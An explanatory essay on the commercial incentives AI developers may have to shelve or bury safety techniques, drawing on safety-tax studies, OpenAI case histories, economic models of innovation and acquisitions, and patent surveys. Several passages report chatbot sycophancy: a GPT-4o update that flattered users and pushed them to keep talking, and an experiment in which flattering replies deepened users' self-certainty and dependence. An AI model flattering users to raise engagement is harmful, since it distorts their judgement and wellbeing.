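# Do AI Developers Have Reasons to Shelve or Bury Safety Techniques?

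## What shelving a safety technique means and how it can be shown

AI developers are companies that train AI models and sell access to them or to products built on them. They also work on safety techniques, which are methods that make those products less likely to cause harm, such as a filter or a change to how the company trains the model. Some safety techniques cause the developer to lose customers or money. Shelving means stopping or indefinitely delaying the development or deployment of a technique that the developer controls. There is a good deal of evidence related to whether AI developers have commercial reasons to shelve safety techniques, and whether they act on those reasons, but not much of it answers these questions directly.

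A small case from OpenAI shows why. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. One idea that came out of the study was to nudge people in very long sessions to take a break, which would reduce use of the product if it worked. The researchers were unsure how hard to push the product team for it, and the idea lapsed. OpenAI revived it months later, after reports of severe effects on some users, and ChatGPT now has break reminders. OpenAI may have let the idea drop because it would have reduced use, but three employees told Hill and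 Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough to build on.

### Four ways to hold a technique back

The plainest way is not to deploy it. The technique exists, it does its job in tests, and the product ships without it.

Delay is harder to classify as shelving, because firms choose every release date and sometimes need the time to finish engineering work. A delay becomes shelving when the firm keeps postponing release without naming a condition that would end the wait.

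Burying means withholding findings about a harm or a remedy from the public, regulators or other researchers. A firm can bury the research on a remedy it uses in its own product, or shelve a remedy whose research it has published. OpenAI published its study of heavy users in March 2025, months before the break reminders appeared, so it did not bury the finding behind them, whether or not it shelved the reminders.

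Finally, a firm can buy another company, or the rights to its project, to end a project that would compete with the buyer's own product. Economists call this a killer acquisition. It is hard to show that an acquisition fits this definition because the definition depends on the buyer's purpose, and buyers also close projects because they turn out to be bad or because they wanted the staff.

### What a safety technique can cost

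Researchers use the term safety tax, or alignment tax, for the extra cost or lost performance of a safe system compared with an unsafe equivalent. Three losses matter commercially: capability, engagement and profit margin.

*SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, defines the tax in terms of capability, or what the model can do. The tax is the drop in the model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score doesn't drop. It can be very large. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on short, direct refusals. The share of safe answers on three tests of harmful requests rose from 38.3% to 99.5%, but average accuracy on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5%, which would make the model nearly impossible to sell.

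The same team then had the model rewrite the training examples in its own words before learning from them. Safety was 96.3% and reasoning accuracy was 48.7%. The loss in reasoning accuracy fell from about 39 points to about 9, so most of the original loss came from training data that matched the model poorly. A developer who saw only the first result would have had an honest reason to abandon the technique. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate safety, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

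The tax can be negative. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI at the time, notes that human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions over the raw 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Leike also suggests expressing the tax in money, based on how much extra computing the safer model needs to match the other model's performance. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.

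Engagement is how much people use the product and whether they come back. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. Those who got the flattering version became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to return to the chatbot for similar questions. They stated this intention after one conversation, and their actual return visits could differ. The result still suggests that the market won't remove flattery, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to curb it.

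Safety checks use computing power, which reduces margin, the amount left from each sale after the cost of providing the service. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives an unusually concrete figure. The company runs a model that reasons about whether content breaks a written safety policy, and in some launches this kind of reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power. OpenAI lowers the cost by using smaller, faster classifiers to pick out content that needs a careful look, and by sometimes running the check without making the user wait for it. The 16% figure is evidence that OpenAI had a motive to shelve the technique, but the company used it anyway.

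Margin also includes time. Leike reports that the alignment pipeline for GPT-3 took about nine months at first and about three once OpenAI could reuse its code and data, and each day of delay loses revenue from customers who would have paid for the unaligned model. Even a monopolist would lose this revenue, and competition adds to the pressure because customers can leave for a less careful rival. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with tighter restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption than either, though Leike warns that the products also differed in other ways.

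### Four questions to ask of any case

A cost gives a firm a motive, and plenty of firms have motives they never act on. To show that a firm held back a safety technique for commercial reasons, an outsider needs answers to four questions:

1. Did the technique work?
2. Did the firm know it?
3. Did expected commercial loss decide the matter?
4. Would the firm otherwise have used the technique?

It can be hard to tell whether a safety technique worked. Most research projects fail for ordinary reasons, and many of the rest succeed only partly. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool in which a second AI model checks a chatbot's replies and flags problems such as flattery or overconfidence. They gave it to 45 frequent chatbot users for two weeks. Nearly all of them reported being more aware of possible harms, but this did not necessarily lead to any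 discernible change in behaviour. A developer could cite the uncertain effect on behaviour as a reason not to build such warnings into its own chatbot, even though a critic could cite the increased awareness as evidence that they work.

Outsiders can see little of what the firm knew. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything outsiders can use, and that training such a system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent researchers cannot simply repeat the work. Secrecy is weak evidence either way. On training data, for example, the report lists legitimate reasons for saying little (intellectual property, competitive advantage, security) and adds that silence can also conceal bad practice. A firm is also made up of many people, who may disagree. At OpenAI, some staff thought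 the heavy-use study justified a new feature and others thought it too weak, and it is not clear whose view should count as the company's knowledge.

Motive is the hardest of the four, I think most readers would agree, because the evidence for it sits in internal messages and meetings.

Two episodes at OpenAI show how much outsiders depend on what employees or the company choose to disclose about a decision. In April 2025 the company tested several candidate updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users of one version were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version flattered people and was too eager to keep them talking, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI gave more weight to the usage figures. It released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*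 (2025) describes the update's effects as unintended.

In the other episode, the reverse happened, and the public reason was commercial while the private one was partly about safety. OpenAI retired GPT-4o altogether in February 2026 and officially attributed the decision to declining traffic. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* describes the model as an internal growth engine, credited with big jumps in daily users. Yet officials said in internal meetings that they were dropping it partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain, according to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima ran as *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*. Anyone who inferred the motive from the press statement would have missed the safety concern and judged the company too harshly.

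The remaining step is to show that the developer would have used the technique if it hadn't threatened revenue. Developers drop techniques for other reasons too. A team with ten promising ideas and staff for three will drop seven of them whatever the effect on revenue, and a technique may also raise too many false alarms or lose out to a better one. An outsider can sometimes compare the firm with a similar one that had no sales at risk, or with the same firm after circumstances changed. OpenAI adopted break reminders after reports of serious harm, but either commercial motives or the state of the evidence could explain why it hadn't done so earlier, because by then the evidence for the feature had become stronger and doing nothing had become more expensive.

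### Underinvestment is something else

A firm can shelve only a technique it has developed. A firm that never develops one may instead have underinvested, meaning it spent less on safety than would have been best for its customers or for society. The usual explanation for underinvestment is that someone else bears the harm. Bengio and colleagues give the example of non-consensual intimate images, where the victims suffer harms that the maker of the AI system does not.

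Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a case in which accidents cost an AI provider's business customers money but cost the provider nothing directly. The provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a booking chatbot. It first chooses how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over the access fee. The agencies add safety training of their own and then compete for travellers. The provider gains from a safer model only through the fees, and bargaining leaves part of the benefit with the agencies, so the provider may spend too little. Competition, by contrast, generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

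Tsoy assumes that additional safety training never makes an AI model less useful, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The first assumption helps distinguish underinvestment from shelving, because underinvestment occurs in Tsoy's model even though extra safety work doesn't reduce capability and nobody suppresses anything. A firm can only shelve something it already has, such as a prototype, a patent, a test result, or a project that came with an acquisition. Shelving may therefore leave dated records of a decision, while underinvestment leaves at most a small budget line. The distinction is less clear when a firm stops funding something half built. A reasonable test is whether the firm already had results good enough to justify continuing.

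### Some terms from law and medicine

Much of the best evidence comes from older industries, and it takes a few institutions for granted.

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for twenty years from the filing date. In return, the owner publishes how the invention works, but generally has no duty to use it. A firm can therefore patent a safer design, keep selling the old one, and sue a rival that builds the safer one.

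In merger review, competition authorities examine company purchases, usually before they close. In the United States the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice do this, and in the European Union the European Commission reviews the larger deals. The authorities can seek to block a purchase or attach conditions to it. Buyers usually have to report only deals above a certain size, so the purchase of a small start-up may go through without review.

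A cartel is a group of competitors that agree not to compete, typically on prices, output or territory. Competitors can also agree to hold back a technology. Because cartels are secret, authorities offer leniency, which means reduced or cancelled fines for the member that reports the others.

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over internal documents. It is especially broad in the United States, and many old memos and emails become public through it. Cases that settle early may never reach discovery, and judges can keep documents under seal.

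Economists know more about abandoned drugs than about abandoned safety features, partly because drugs go through a standard sequence of trials and software does not. Companies test new drugs on people in three phases before asking for approval. Phase 1 checks safety and dose, usually in a few dozen people, who are often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests the drug on a larger group of patients, up to several hundred, for signs that it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Most candidates drop out before the end. Because the phases are standard and public registers list many trials, researchers can compare a project that stopped with others that had got equally far.

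### What each kind of evidence can show

Court records come closest to answering all four questions, but they exist only where someone sued or an authority investigated. Statistical studies cover many more firms but usually cannot show why a particular project ended.

| Evidence | What it can show at best | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Economic theory | When holding back pays, for instance because a new product would take sales from the firm's existing ones (the replacement effect) | Whether any firm did it |
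| Patent surveys and records | How many patents go unused, and the reasons owners give | Whether the unused inventions worked |
| Statistical studies of acquisitions | Whether buyers end competing projects more often than comparable ones | The reason in a single case |
| Court and enforcement records | What particular people knew, wrote and decided | How common the conduct is |
| Experiments | The size of the loss in capability or use | Whether that loss decided anything |
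| The long case of OpenAI's text watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words | How one developer handled one technique over time | Whether the case is typical |
| Reports from inside AI companies | What staff saw and argued about | The views of those who did not talk |
| Results of disclosure rules and antitrust enforcement | Which cases authorities caught | How many they missed |

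## Economic theory of when a firm gains by holding back a safer method

Suppose a company earns 100 from a product and has partly built a safer version. Finishing the safer version would cost 20 and raise total earnings to only 110, because it would attract a few new customers but most buyers would be switching from the old version. The company would stop development because it would have 90 left if it finished and 100 if it didn't.

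A newcomer with the same half-built product would finish it. The newcomer has no older sales to lose, so if the finished product would earn it 55, it would make 35 after paying the 20. The two companies have the same technology and the same costs, but they decide differently because one of them already sells something that the safer product would replace.

### Why an established seller gains less from a new product

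Economists call a monopolist's weaker motive to innovate the replacement effect. Kenneth Arrow set out the reasoning in 1962 for an invention that makes an existing good cheaper to produce. A monopolist that no one can challenge earns a profit P before the invention and P′ after it, so the invention is worth P′ − P to it. An outside inventor can instead license the invention to a competitive industry, whose firms start with no profit above their costs, and collect royalties. If the invention lowers costs far enough, the royalties equal P′. The monopolist therefore gains P less than the outside inventor, because it was already earning that profit.

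In a simple market where 100 − p units sell at a price of p and each unit costs 60 to make, a monopolist charges 80, sells 20 units and earns 400. An invention that cuts the cost to 10 would be worth 2,025 to an outside inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry, and 1,625 to the monopolist. If it cut the cost only to 50, the inventor could charge a royalty of 10 on each of the 40 units sold and collect 400, while the monopolist would gain 225. The monopolist's incentive is therefore 80% of the inventor's for the large improvement but only 56% for the small one. Most safety techniques probably resemble the small one, because they improve a product that people already buy and bring in little new revenue.

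Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent anything in its own market. Most companies have to worry about newcomers, which changes what a new product is worth to them.

### Paying to keep a rival out

If the newcomer in the example launches its safer product, the established company's (the incumbent's) earnings fall from 100 to 50. The incumbent therefore has 50 at stake, while the newcomer has only 35. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery based an argument about pre-emption on this kind of asymmetry. Two competing sellers usually earn less in total than one seller who controls both products, so the incumbent can afford to pay more for the patent than the newcomer can.

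Patenting first can pay off for the incumbent even if it is worse at research. Suppose the research behind the patent would cost the newcomer 30 and the incumbent 45. The incumbent keeps 55 if it spends the 45 and patents first, and 50 if it lets the newcomer in. Once it holds the patent, it can again either spend 20 to gain 10 or leave the invention unused.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that this depends on a hidden assumption that the winner of the race can't sell the patent afterwards. If it can, the more efficient newcomer always wins. In the example, the newcomer would do the research for 30 and then sell the result to the incumbent. This is a good objection to the idea that incumbents waste money on inefficient research, but the incumbent still has no reason to finish the safer product once it owns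 the patent.

The replacement effect makes an incumbent slow to launch new products, even though pre-emption makes it eager to own them. Gilbert revisited the balance between these effects in slides published by the think tank ITIF (2021). He answered "probably yes" to whether there should be a presumption that monopoly harms innovation, but added that mergers reduce the incentive to innovate only in some circumstances.

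### Buying a project in order to end it

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, in *Killer Acquisitions*, combine the two effects in a model with three stages. First, an incumbent decides whether to buy a start-up that has a single unfinished project. Next, whoever owns the project decides whether to pay for the rest of its development. Finally, the firms that have products compete for customers. Solving the model means working backwards, because the incumbent's decision to buy depends on what it would do with the project.

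At the last date, a finished product adds 55 to the start-up's earnings, which were zero, and 10 to the incumbent's, which were 100. At the middle date, the owner therefore continues if

chance of success × added earnings − remaining cost ≥ what the project would fetch if abandoned.

If success is certain and an abandoned project is worth nothing, the start-up continues development at any cost up to 55, but the incumbent does so only up to 10. At costs between 10 and 55, including the cost of 20, the product is finished only if the start-up owns it.

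The start-up can make 35 on its own and won't sell for less. The incumbent will pay up to 50, the amount it would lose to the new competitor. Any price between 35 and 50 leaves both better off. At 40, for example, the start-up has 5 more than it would have made alone, and the incumbent keeps 60 instead of 50. The incumbent then ends the project, because finishing it would still cost 20 and bring in only 10.

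Uncertainty makes such a project cheaper to buy. If it has an even chance of working, the start-up expects to clear 7.5 (half of 55, minus the 20), while the incumbent expects to lose 25. The incumbent can therefore offer more than three times what the project is worth to the start-up. An outsider would also find it harder to show afterwards that the purchase did harm, since half of such projects would have failed anyway.

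If a regulator allowed the purchase but required the incumbent to finish the product, the incumbent would end up with 90 less the price. That is still more than 50 if the price is below 40, so the sale would go through at a price between 35 and 40. Customers would get the safer product but not the competition. Cunningham and colleagues call this version "acquire to continue". In their model it can also be profitable, because one owner of both products can keep prices higher than two rivals would.

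In this model, buying and ending a project makes sense only under several conditions. The most important is overlap, meaning that the project would compete with something the buyer already sells. Without overlap, the project is worth the same to buyer and seller, and the buyer gains nothing by ending it. Finishing the project must also cost money, since an owner with a finished product would sell it.

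Competition weakens the motive. If the incumbent is one of many sellers, a new product takes most of its customers from the others, so the incumbent has less to protect. An incumbent whose patent is about to expire also has less to protect, because cheap copies will soon take its profit anyway. Cunningham and colleagues tested these predictions in drug development and found that buyers were less likely to continue projects that overlapped with their own products.

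The harm to society is less clear than the harm to customers. The prospect of a generous buyout may encourage people to start projects that would not otherwise exist, so Cunningham and colleagues call the overall effect on welfare ambiguous. They also assume that the law protects inventions well and that buyer and seller agree on the project's chances of success. Both assumptions fit a patented drug better than a method for training a chatbot.

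### What is different about safety

So far the incumbent has paid nothing for the harm its old product does. Suppose instead that it expects to pay 15 in claims if it keeps selling the old version, and nothing if it replaces it with the safer one. Keeping the old version is then worth 85 and finishing the safer one is worth 90, so the incumbent finishes it. It would do the same for any expected liability above 10.

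Even with liability, the incumbent still has a reason to buy the start-up, since it earns more without a competitor. But liability changes what the incumbent does with the project afterwards.

But the 15 is an expected payment, so it shrinks if victims can't prove their case. If half the harm never leads to a successful claim, the company expects to pay 7.5. The old version is then worth 92.5, and stopping is profitable again. AI developers may often be in this position. Bengio and colleagues point out that harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice, partly because developers don't publish full information about how they manage risk. Responsibility is also spread across the developer, the company that builds an application on its model, the company that deploys it and the user. Diffuse or delayed harms weaken the incentive further. If a million people each suffer a little damage,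 the total can be large even though no one person has a reason to sue.

Liability matters most when the victims aren't customers, as with scams written with a chatbot. A filter that blocks such scams mostly protects people who pay the developer nothing, while its false alarms inconvenience paying customers.

A safer design can also become evidence against the old one. In much of the United States, a person who claims that a product's design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative existed, and a company that has built and tested a safer version has supplied that proof. If launching the safer product would cost the company 10 in stronger claims from people already hurt by the old one, finishing it is worth 80 and keeping the old version is worth 85. Liability for past sales can therefore cancel the effect of liability for future sales.

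American courts have a rule that reduces this problem. Claimants generally can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the earlier product was defective, although they can use it to show that the improvement was feasible if the company denies this. The rule doesn't help a company that tested a safer design before the accident and left it unused. Such a company would have been better off in court if it had either deployed the design or never tested it. The law therefore makes it risky to shelve a proven technique, but it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to discourage testing one.

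The model of Cunningham and colleagues also differs from the AI case in how a new product affects earnings. In the model, a second product never lowers its owner's total earnings, so a finished product always reaches the market. A safety technique often changes the existing product instead, and the change can lower total earnings. If a less flattering chatbot would earn 95 where the current one earns 100, the developer has a reason to shelve the change even when it is complete and costs nothing to switch on, and even without a competitor or an acquisition. This situation is simpler than the one economists have studied most, and it is probably more common for AI developers.

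*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) remarks that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and calls for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers adopt the best practices available. The remark shows that useful methods go unused. This would fit with developers considering a particular method and rejecting it to protect revenue, but they may instead have been in a hurry or not have known how to apply it.

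### Why shelving may not pay

The incumbent in the example stops because the safer version brings in only 10 more than the old one. If it brought in 25 more, finishing would be worth 105 and the replacement effect would no longer determine the incumbent's choice. Customers pay for safety when a failure would hurt them. A bank, for example, will pay extra for a customer-service chatbot that doesn't invent loan terms. In some markets an unsafe product hardly sells, and *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives self-driving cars as an example.

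This argument is weaker where customers like the thing that harms them. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the people who rated themselves more likely to return to a flattering chatbot were not asking for a safer product. Customers also can't pay extra for a safety improvement they have no way of noticing.

An accident can harm a company's reputation as well as make it liable for damages. A one-in-five chance of a scandal that would cost 75 affects the calculation as much as an expected liability of 15. Experts who commented on competition for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, were divided. One expected market forces to push firms to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable". Another comment was that developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979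 accident at a US nuclear plant, because of the public and regulatory backlash.

The Three Mile Island nuclear accident led to stricter rules for every American nuclear operator, including those that had been careful. An AI developer that expects an accident anywhere to hurt the whole industry similarly has a reason to want safer rivals, but it bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness.

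Published methods are the hardest to suppress. Suppose five other teams can build the safer product from a research paper. If the incumbent buys one start-up for 40, the other teams still enter the market, so the purchase protects nothing. Buying all five at 35 each would cost 175 and save only 50. Regularly paying off challengers would also attract more of them. Once a competing launch is certain, even the replacement effect disappears, because the incumbent will lose the old sales whether or not it releases its own safer version.

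However, companies have less reason to develop a method that anyone can copy. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a review of research on competition and innovation, concludes that competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate when the innovator gets exclusive rights and weakens it when the rights are not exclusive, though there are important exceptions. Much of what developers know about safety training is in published papers, so Gilbert's conclusion gives some reason to expect that companies will do too little of this research, but not that anyone could bury it.

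Many safety products also lack the overlap that a killer acquisition requires. A start-up that sells a filter for other companies' chatbots doesn't take customers from a developer that sells chatbots. If anything, a good filter makes the chatbots easier to sell. The developer might want to own the filter to keep it from rivals, but it would then use the filter itself.

Together, these points make a strong case that buying a company to bury a published technique would waste money. They do less to rule out a developer leaving its own technique switched off when users would notice and dislike it and the benefits would go to other people.

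### Models of AI developers in a race

Economists and computer scientists have also modeled AI developers specifically. Most of these models concern how much a developer invests in safety, or whether it takes the time to make its systems safe. None shows that a developer would shelve a finished technique, but they help identify when being safe benefits a developer.

The simplest case is a race, in which less careful rivals put pressure on everyone else to hurry. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models when this pressure leads teams to skip safety precautions. Two teams compete over many rounds for a large prize. In each round, a team can follow the precautions, which costs money and time, or skip them and move faster. A team that skips them risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained.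 Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

The outcome depends on the size of that risk and on how much faster a team moves by skipping precautions. If it moves 1.5 times as fast, the formulas of Han and colleagues imply that teams take precautions out of self-interest when the risk of disaster is above about 78%. Between about 33% and 78%, they would all be better off if everyone took precautions, but they tend to skip them. Below about 33%, the teams as a group do better by skipping them.

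The last result arises because the model counts only the teams' own gains and losses and leaves out harm a disaster would do to the public. If the model included that harm, the range in which private and public interests conflict would be wider.

The teams in this model choose not to use precautions that already exist, which makes it closer to shelving than the other models of AI development discussed here. But their motive differs from the one Arrow described, because a team skips precautions to get ahead of a rival and would do so even if it had no existing product to protect.

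Jensen and colleagues let each developer decide how much to spend on safety. Developers buy computing power and divide it between making their systems perform better and making them safer:

- performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β
- safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Here safety means the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly results improve with more computing power. The number θ is the safety tax. If θ is large, a more capable system is much harder to make safe. If it is zero, capability makes no difference, and if it is negative, a more capable system is easier to make safe. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. The winner receives a prize if there is no disaster, and everyone suffers a loss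 if there is one.

Jensen and colleagues found that, for identical developers, a higher price of computing power makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β and more likely if θ is smaller. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that the dividing line is at θ = 1, and cheaper chips let every developer double its spending on both safety and performance. Performance rises by 41% whatever θ is. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29%, because the extra capability creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve by 19%.

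A second result is that if one developer's computing power is subsidised enough, its competitors effectively drop out and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. The probability of a disaster then approaches zero. A smaller subsidy may make a disaster more likely. Subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rival can also increase the risk, since the rival may neglect safety to keep up.

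This result is compatible with Arrow's finding that a secure monopolist has the weakest reason to introduce something new, though the two seem to conflict. A dominant developer has more room to spend on safety because nobody is close behind it, but it also has more existing sales to lose if the safer system is less popular. Jensen and colleagues leave out this loss of sales, since their developers have nothing on sale when the race begins. They also assume a fixed prize, so a developer with no competition gains nothing from further capability. They established their results by solving the model for many combinations of values, not by mathematical proof, so there may be exceptions among the combinations they didn't test.

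### A developer that sells to competing businesses

Tsoy's model, in which travel agencies compete, is closer to how AI companies make money today. The order of its four stages matters. The developer chooses its own safety training, then bargains over fees. The agencies then add their own safety training and, finally, compete for customers. Tsoy has only the agencies pay for accidents because a developer doesn't fully control how its customers adapt and use the AI model, which makes it hard to hold the developer responsible.

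Accidents become rarer as the number of training examples grows, but each further example helps less than the one before. The developer's examples are also less useful to an agency than the agency's own, because they are less specific to travel. In one version of the formula, 10,000 examples from the developer do as much good as 100 from the agency. But every agency benefits from the developer's work at once.

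Each agency has a target level of safety and makes up any shortfall left by the developer's training. Competition raises this target above the level that is best for the industry as a whole. This happens because an agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs, and part of its gain is business taken from other agencies, which is no gain to the industry. With five agencies whose services are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that a small reduction in one agency's costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that agency as to the industry.

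More competition does not always mean more safety. Each additional agency reduces the sales of the others, and an agency with fewer bookings gains less from preventing mistakes. With five agencies, each still invests slightly less in safety than would be best once the benefits to travellers from cheaper bookings are counted. If their services were much closer substitutes, they would invest more than the best amount.

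The developer has the opposite problem, because its fees recover only part of the benefit. Suppose another round of training would cost 30 and save the agencies a total of 50. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and the agencies pay a flat subscription, the developer gets back only 25, so it doesn't do the training, even though the industry as a whole would gain 20. The agencies would be willing to cover the cost if they could act together, but each negotiates alone, and only after the developer has decided whether to train. In Tsoy's model, developers invest even less when they charge by the amount of text processed than when they charge a subscription.

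As long as the agencies still add training of their own, they make up for this underinvestment and reach the same target. Travellers get an equally safe chatbot, but the industry spends more than it needs to. The chatbot is less safe only if the developer was supplying all of the safety training.

Tsoy finds that moving part of the existing liability from the agencies to the developer changes only the fees, because the developer passes the cost on. Adding new liability usually leads to more safety training, but if it mainly covers accidents that no amount of training would prevent, it reduces profits and therefore the incentive to invest. Competition among developers lowers fees without changing the level of safety.

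These results depend on someone in the supply chain paying for each accident. That assumption is reasonable for a botched booking, but much less so for the harms to third parties and diffuse harms that Bengio and colleagues describe. If an accident costs neither the agency nor the developer anything, it gives neither a reason to prevent it.

Tsoy's exclusion of catastrophic risks matters because a company can't lose more than it has. If a developer worth 100 takes a 1% risk of causing 10,000 in damage, it imposes an expected loss of 100 on the world, but its own expected loss is at most 1. Fines and reputational damage after the event can't make up the difference.

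In Tsoy's model, a developer that already had a better set of safety examples would always use it, because additional safety training never makes the chatbot less useful and the agencies would pay more for the result. Developers in Jensen and colleagues' model would also use any safety work they had already paid for, because it can only improve their odds. In either model, a developer would have a reason to shelve a technique only if it reduced sales once in use or strengthened claims over products already sold.

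## Surveys and records of patents that are never used

A firm that patents an invention to keep out a rival, as in the pre-emption argument, may never use it. Because patents are public, economists can count the inventions that firms own but don't use, and they have found a great many. It is much harder to tell whether firms are holding back good inventions, and the main surveys cover inventions of every kind, not safety techniques in particular.

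### What inventors reported

*Inventors and invention processes in Europe* (Giuri, Mariani and colleagues, 2007) describes PatVal, a survey covering six European countries. *Used, blocking and sleeping patents* (Torrisi, Gambardella and colleagues, 2016) describes its successor, which added the United States, Japan, Israel and more of Europe. In both surveys, inventors reported whether anyone had used or licensed their invention and rated how important various motives had been for patenting it. An unused patent counts as "blocking" if the inventor rated blocking competitors 4 or 5 out of 5 as a motive, and as "sleeping" if not.

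| | Giuri and colleagues | Torrisi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patents covered | Granted by the European Patent Office, first filed 1993–1997 | Applications to the same office, first filed 2003–2005 |
| Sample | 27,531 patents | 124,134 applications |
| Answers | 9,017 (32.8%) | 23,044 (20.0%, leaving out undeliverable letters) |
| Used or licensed | About 64% | 60.6% |
| Unused, blocking | 18.7% | 26.3% |
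| Unused, sleeping | 17.4% | 13.1% |

The higher blocking figure in the second survey doesn't establish a trend. That survey's results on use cover only companies and include Japan, where 36% of patents were unused and blocking, compared with 24% in the United States and 24% in Europe and Israel.

In the first survey, firms with more than 250 employees left about 40% of their patents unused, compared with 18% at firms with fewer than 100. The replacement effect may explain this difference, since large firms have more existing sales to protect. Giuri and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation: a large firm with its own patent department can file cheaply, so it patents minor inventions that a small firm wouldn't bother with. Their figures give this some support, because blocking patents made up just over half of the unused patents at both large and small firms. If large firms left more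 patents unused mainly to block rivals, blocking patents would probably make up a larger share of their unused patents.

### Why an unused patent is weak evidence of suppression

Most patents aren't worth much. Inventors in the first survey estimated what their patent would have sold for on the day it was granted. About 68% said less than €1 million, and about 8% said less than €30,000. These estimates are probably a little high, because when Giuri and colleagues compared inventors' and managers' estimates for 354 French patents, the inventors' were higher.

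Other patents are unused because it is too early to use them. The questionnaire let inventors answer that the owner was still looking into using the patent, and Giuri and colleagues counted that answer as "no". A firm still working on a product was therefore counted the same way as one that had shelved it. Torrisi and colleagues list other innocent reasons for not using a patent. The owner may have failed to turn the invention into a product, found nobody to license it, or decided to wait until the market was less uncertain. By then a better invention may have replaced it.

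The label "blocking" is also weak evidence that a firm buried an invention. It records the inventor's view of the firm's motive, and inventors don't usually set patent strategy. In the second survey, many inventors skipped the questions about use or answered "don't know", which left 11,290 usable answers out of 18,628 for company patents. The rating also concerns why the firm filed the patent, not why it left the invention unused years later. Torrisi and colleagues report that blocking was an important motive for 67% of all patents, used and unused. Together with the figures in the table, this implies that the share was about two thirds for both groups. A blocking motive is therefore almost no help in predicting whether a firm went on to use the invention.

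Suppose a drug company patents ten variants of a molecule and sells the best one. The other nine patents are unused and block competitors, but patients aren't missing a better drug. A survey can't distinguish this case from one in which an unsold variant works as well as the drug on sale and has fewer side effects.

Some of the non-use does look strategic. Torrisi and colleagues found more unused blocking patents where several parties had competed for the same invention and among patents whose claims overlapped with earlier ones. A patent of doubtful validity is a poor basis for a product but can still deter a rival. The surveys, however, do not answer any of the four questions for a particular invention. Court cases can reveal more. In one, the US government accused carmakers of colluding over patents on smog-control equipment.

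### Matching patents to products

Argente, Baslandze and colleagues (2023), in *Patents to Products*, used checkout data rather than anyone's account of a motive. The data covered consumer goods from about 35,000 firms between 2006 and 2015. They assigned each patent to the product category whose description it most resembled. For example, they matched a patent on water-soluble film to Tide Pods laundry detergent, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Big Companies Use Patents to Play Defense* (2026). They then checked whether a firm that filed more patents in a category launched more products there the following year.

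On average, a firm that filed 10% more patents introduced only about 0.4% more products. The increase was about 0.6% for the smallest fifth of firms by sales and about 0.3% for the largest fifth. These two estimates are imprecise, so the gap between them could be due to chance. The gap is somewhat clearer when Argente and colleagues give more weight to products that improve on what was already for sale.

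Their other two results are harder to explain innocently. Among the largest firms, those with more patents had faster sales growth, even after Argente and colleagues accounted for the products the firms launched. When market leaders filed patents, competitors later introduced fewer products in the same categories. Neither pattern appeared for small firms. Argente and colleagues also considered whether large firms were just slower to launch products or were licensing their patents, and rejected both explanations.

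Still, the leaders' patents tended to be less original. They resembled earlier patents more closely, and later patents cited them less often. Sara Moreira, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight that an additional patent costs a large company almost nothing. So the leaders may be filing many patents on minor ideas, and those patents may still deter rivals. In that case, customers would mainly lose the products that rivals didn't launch, rather than a better product that the leader shelved.

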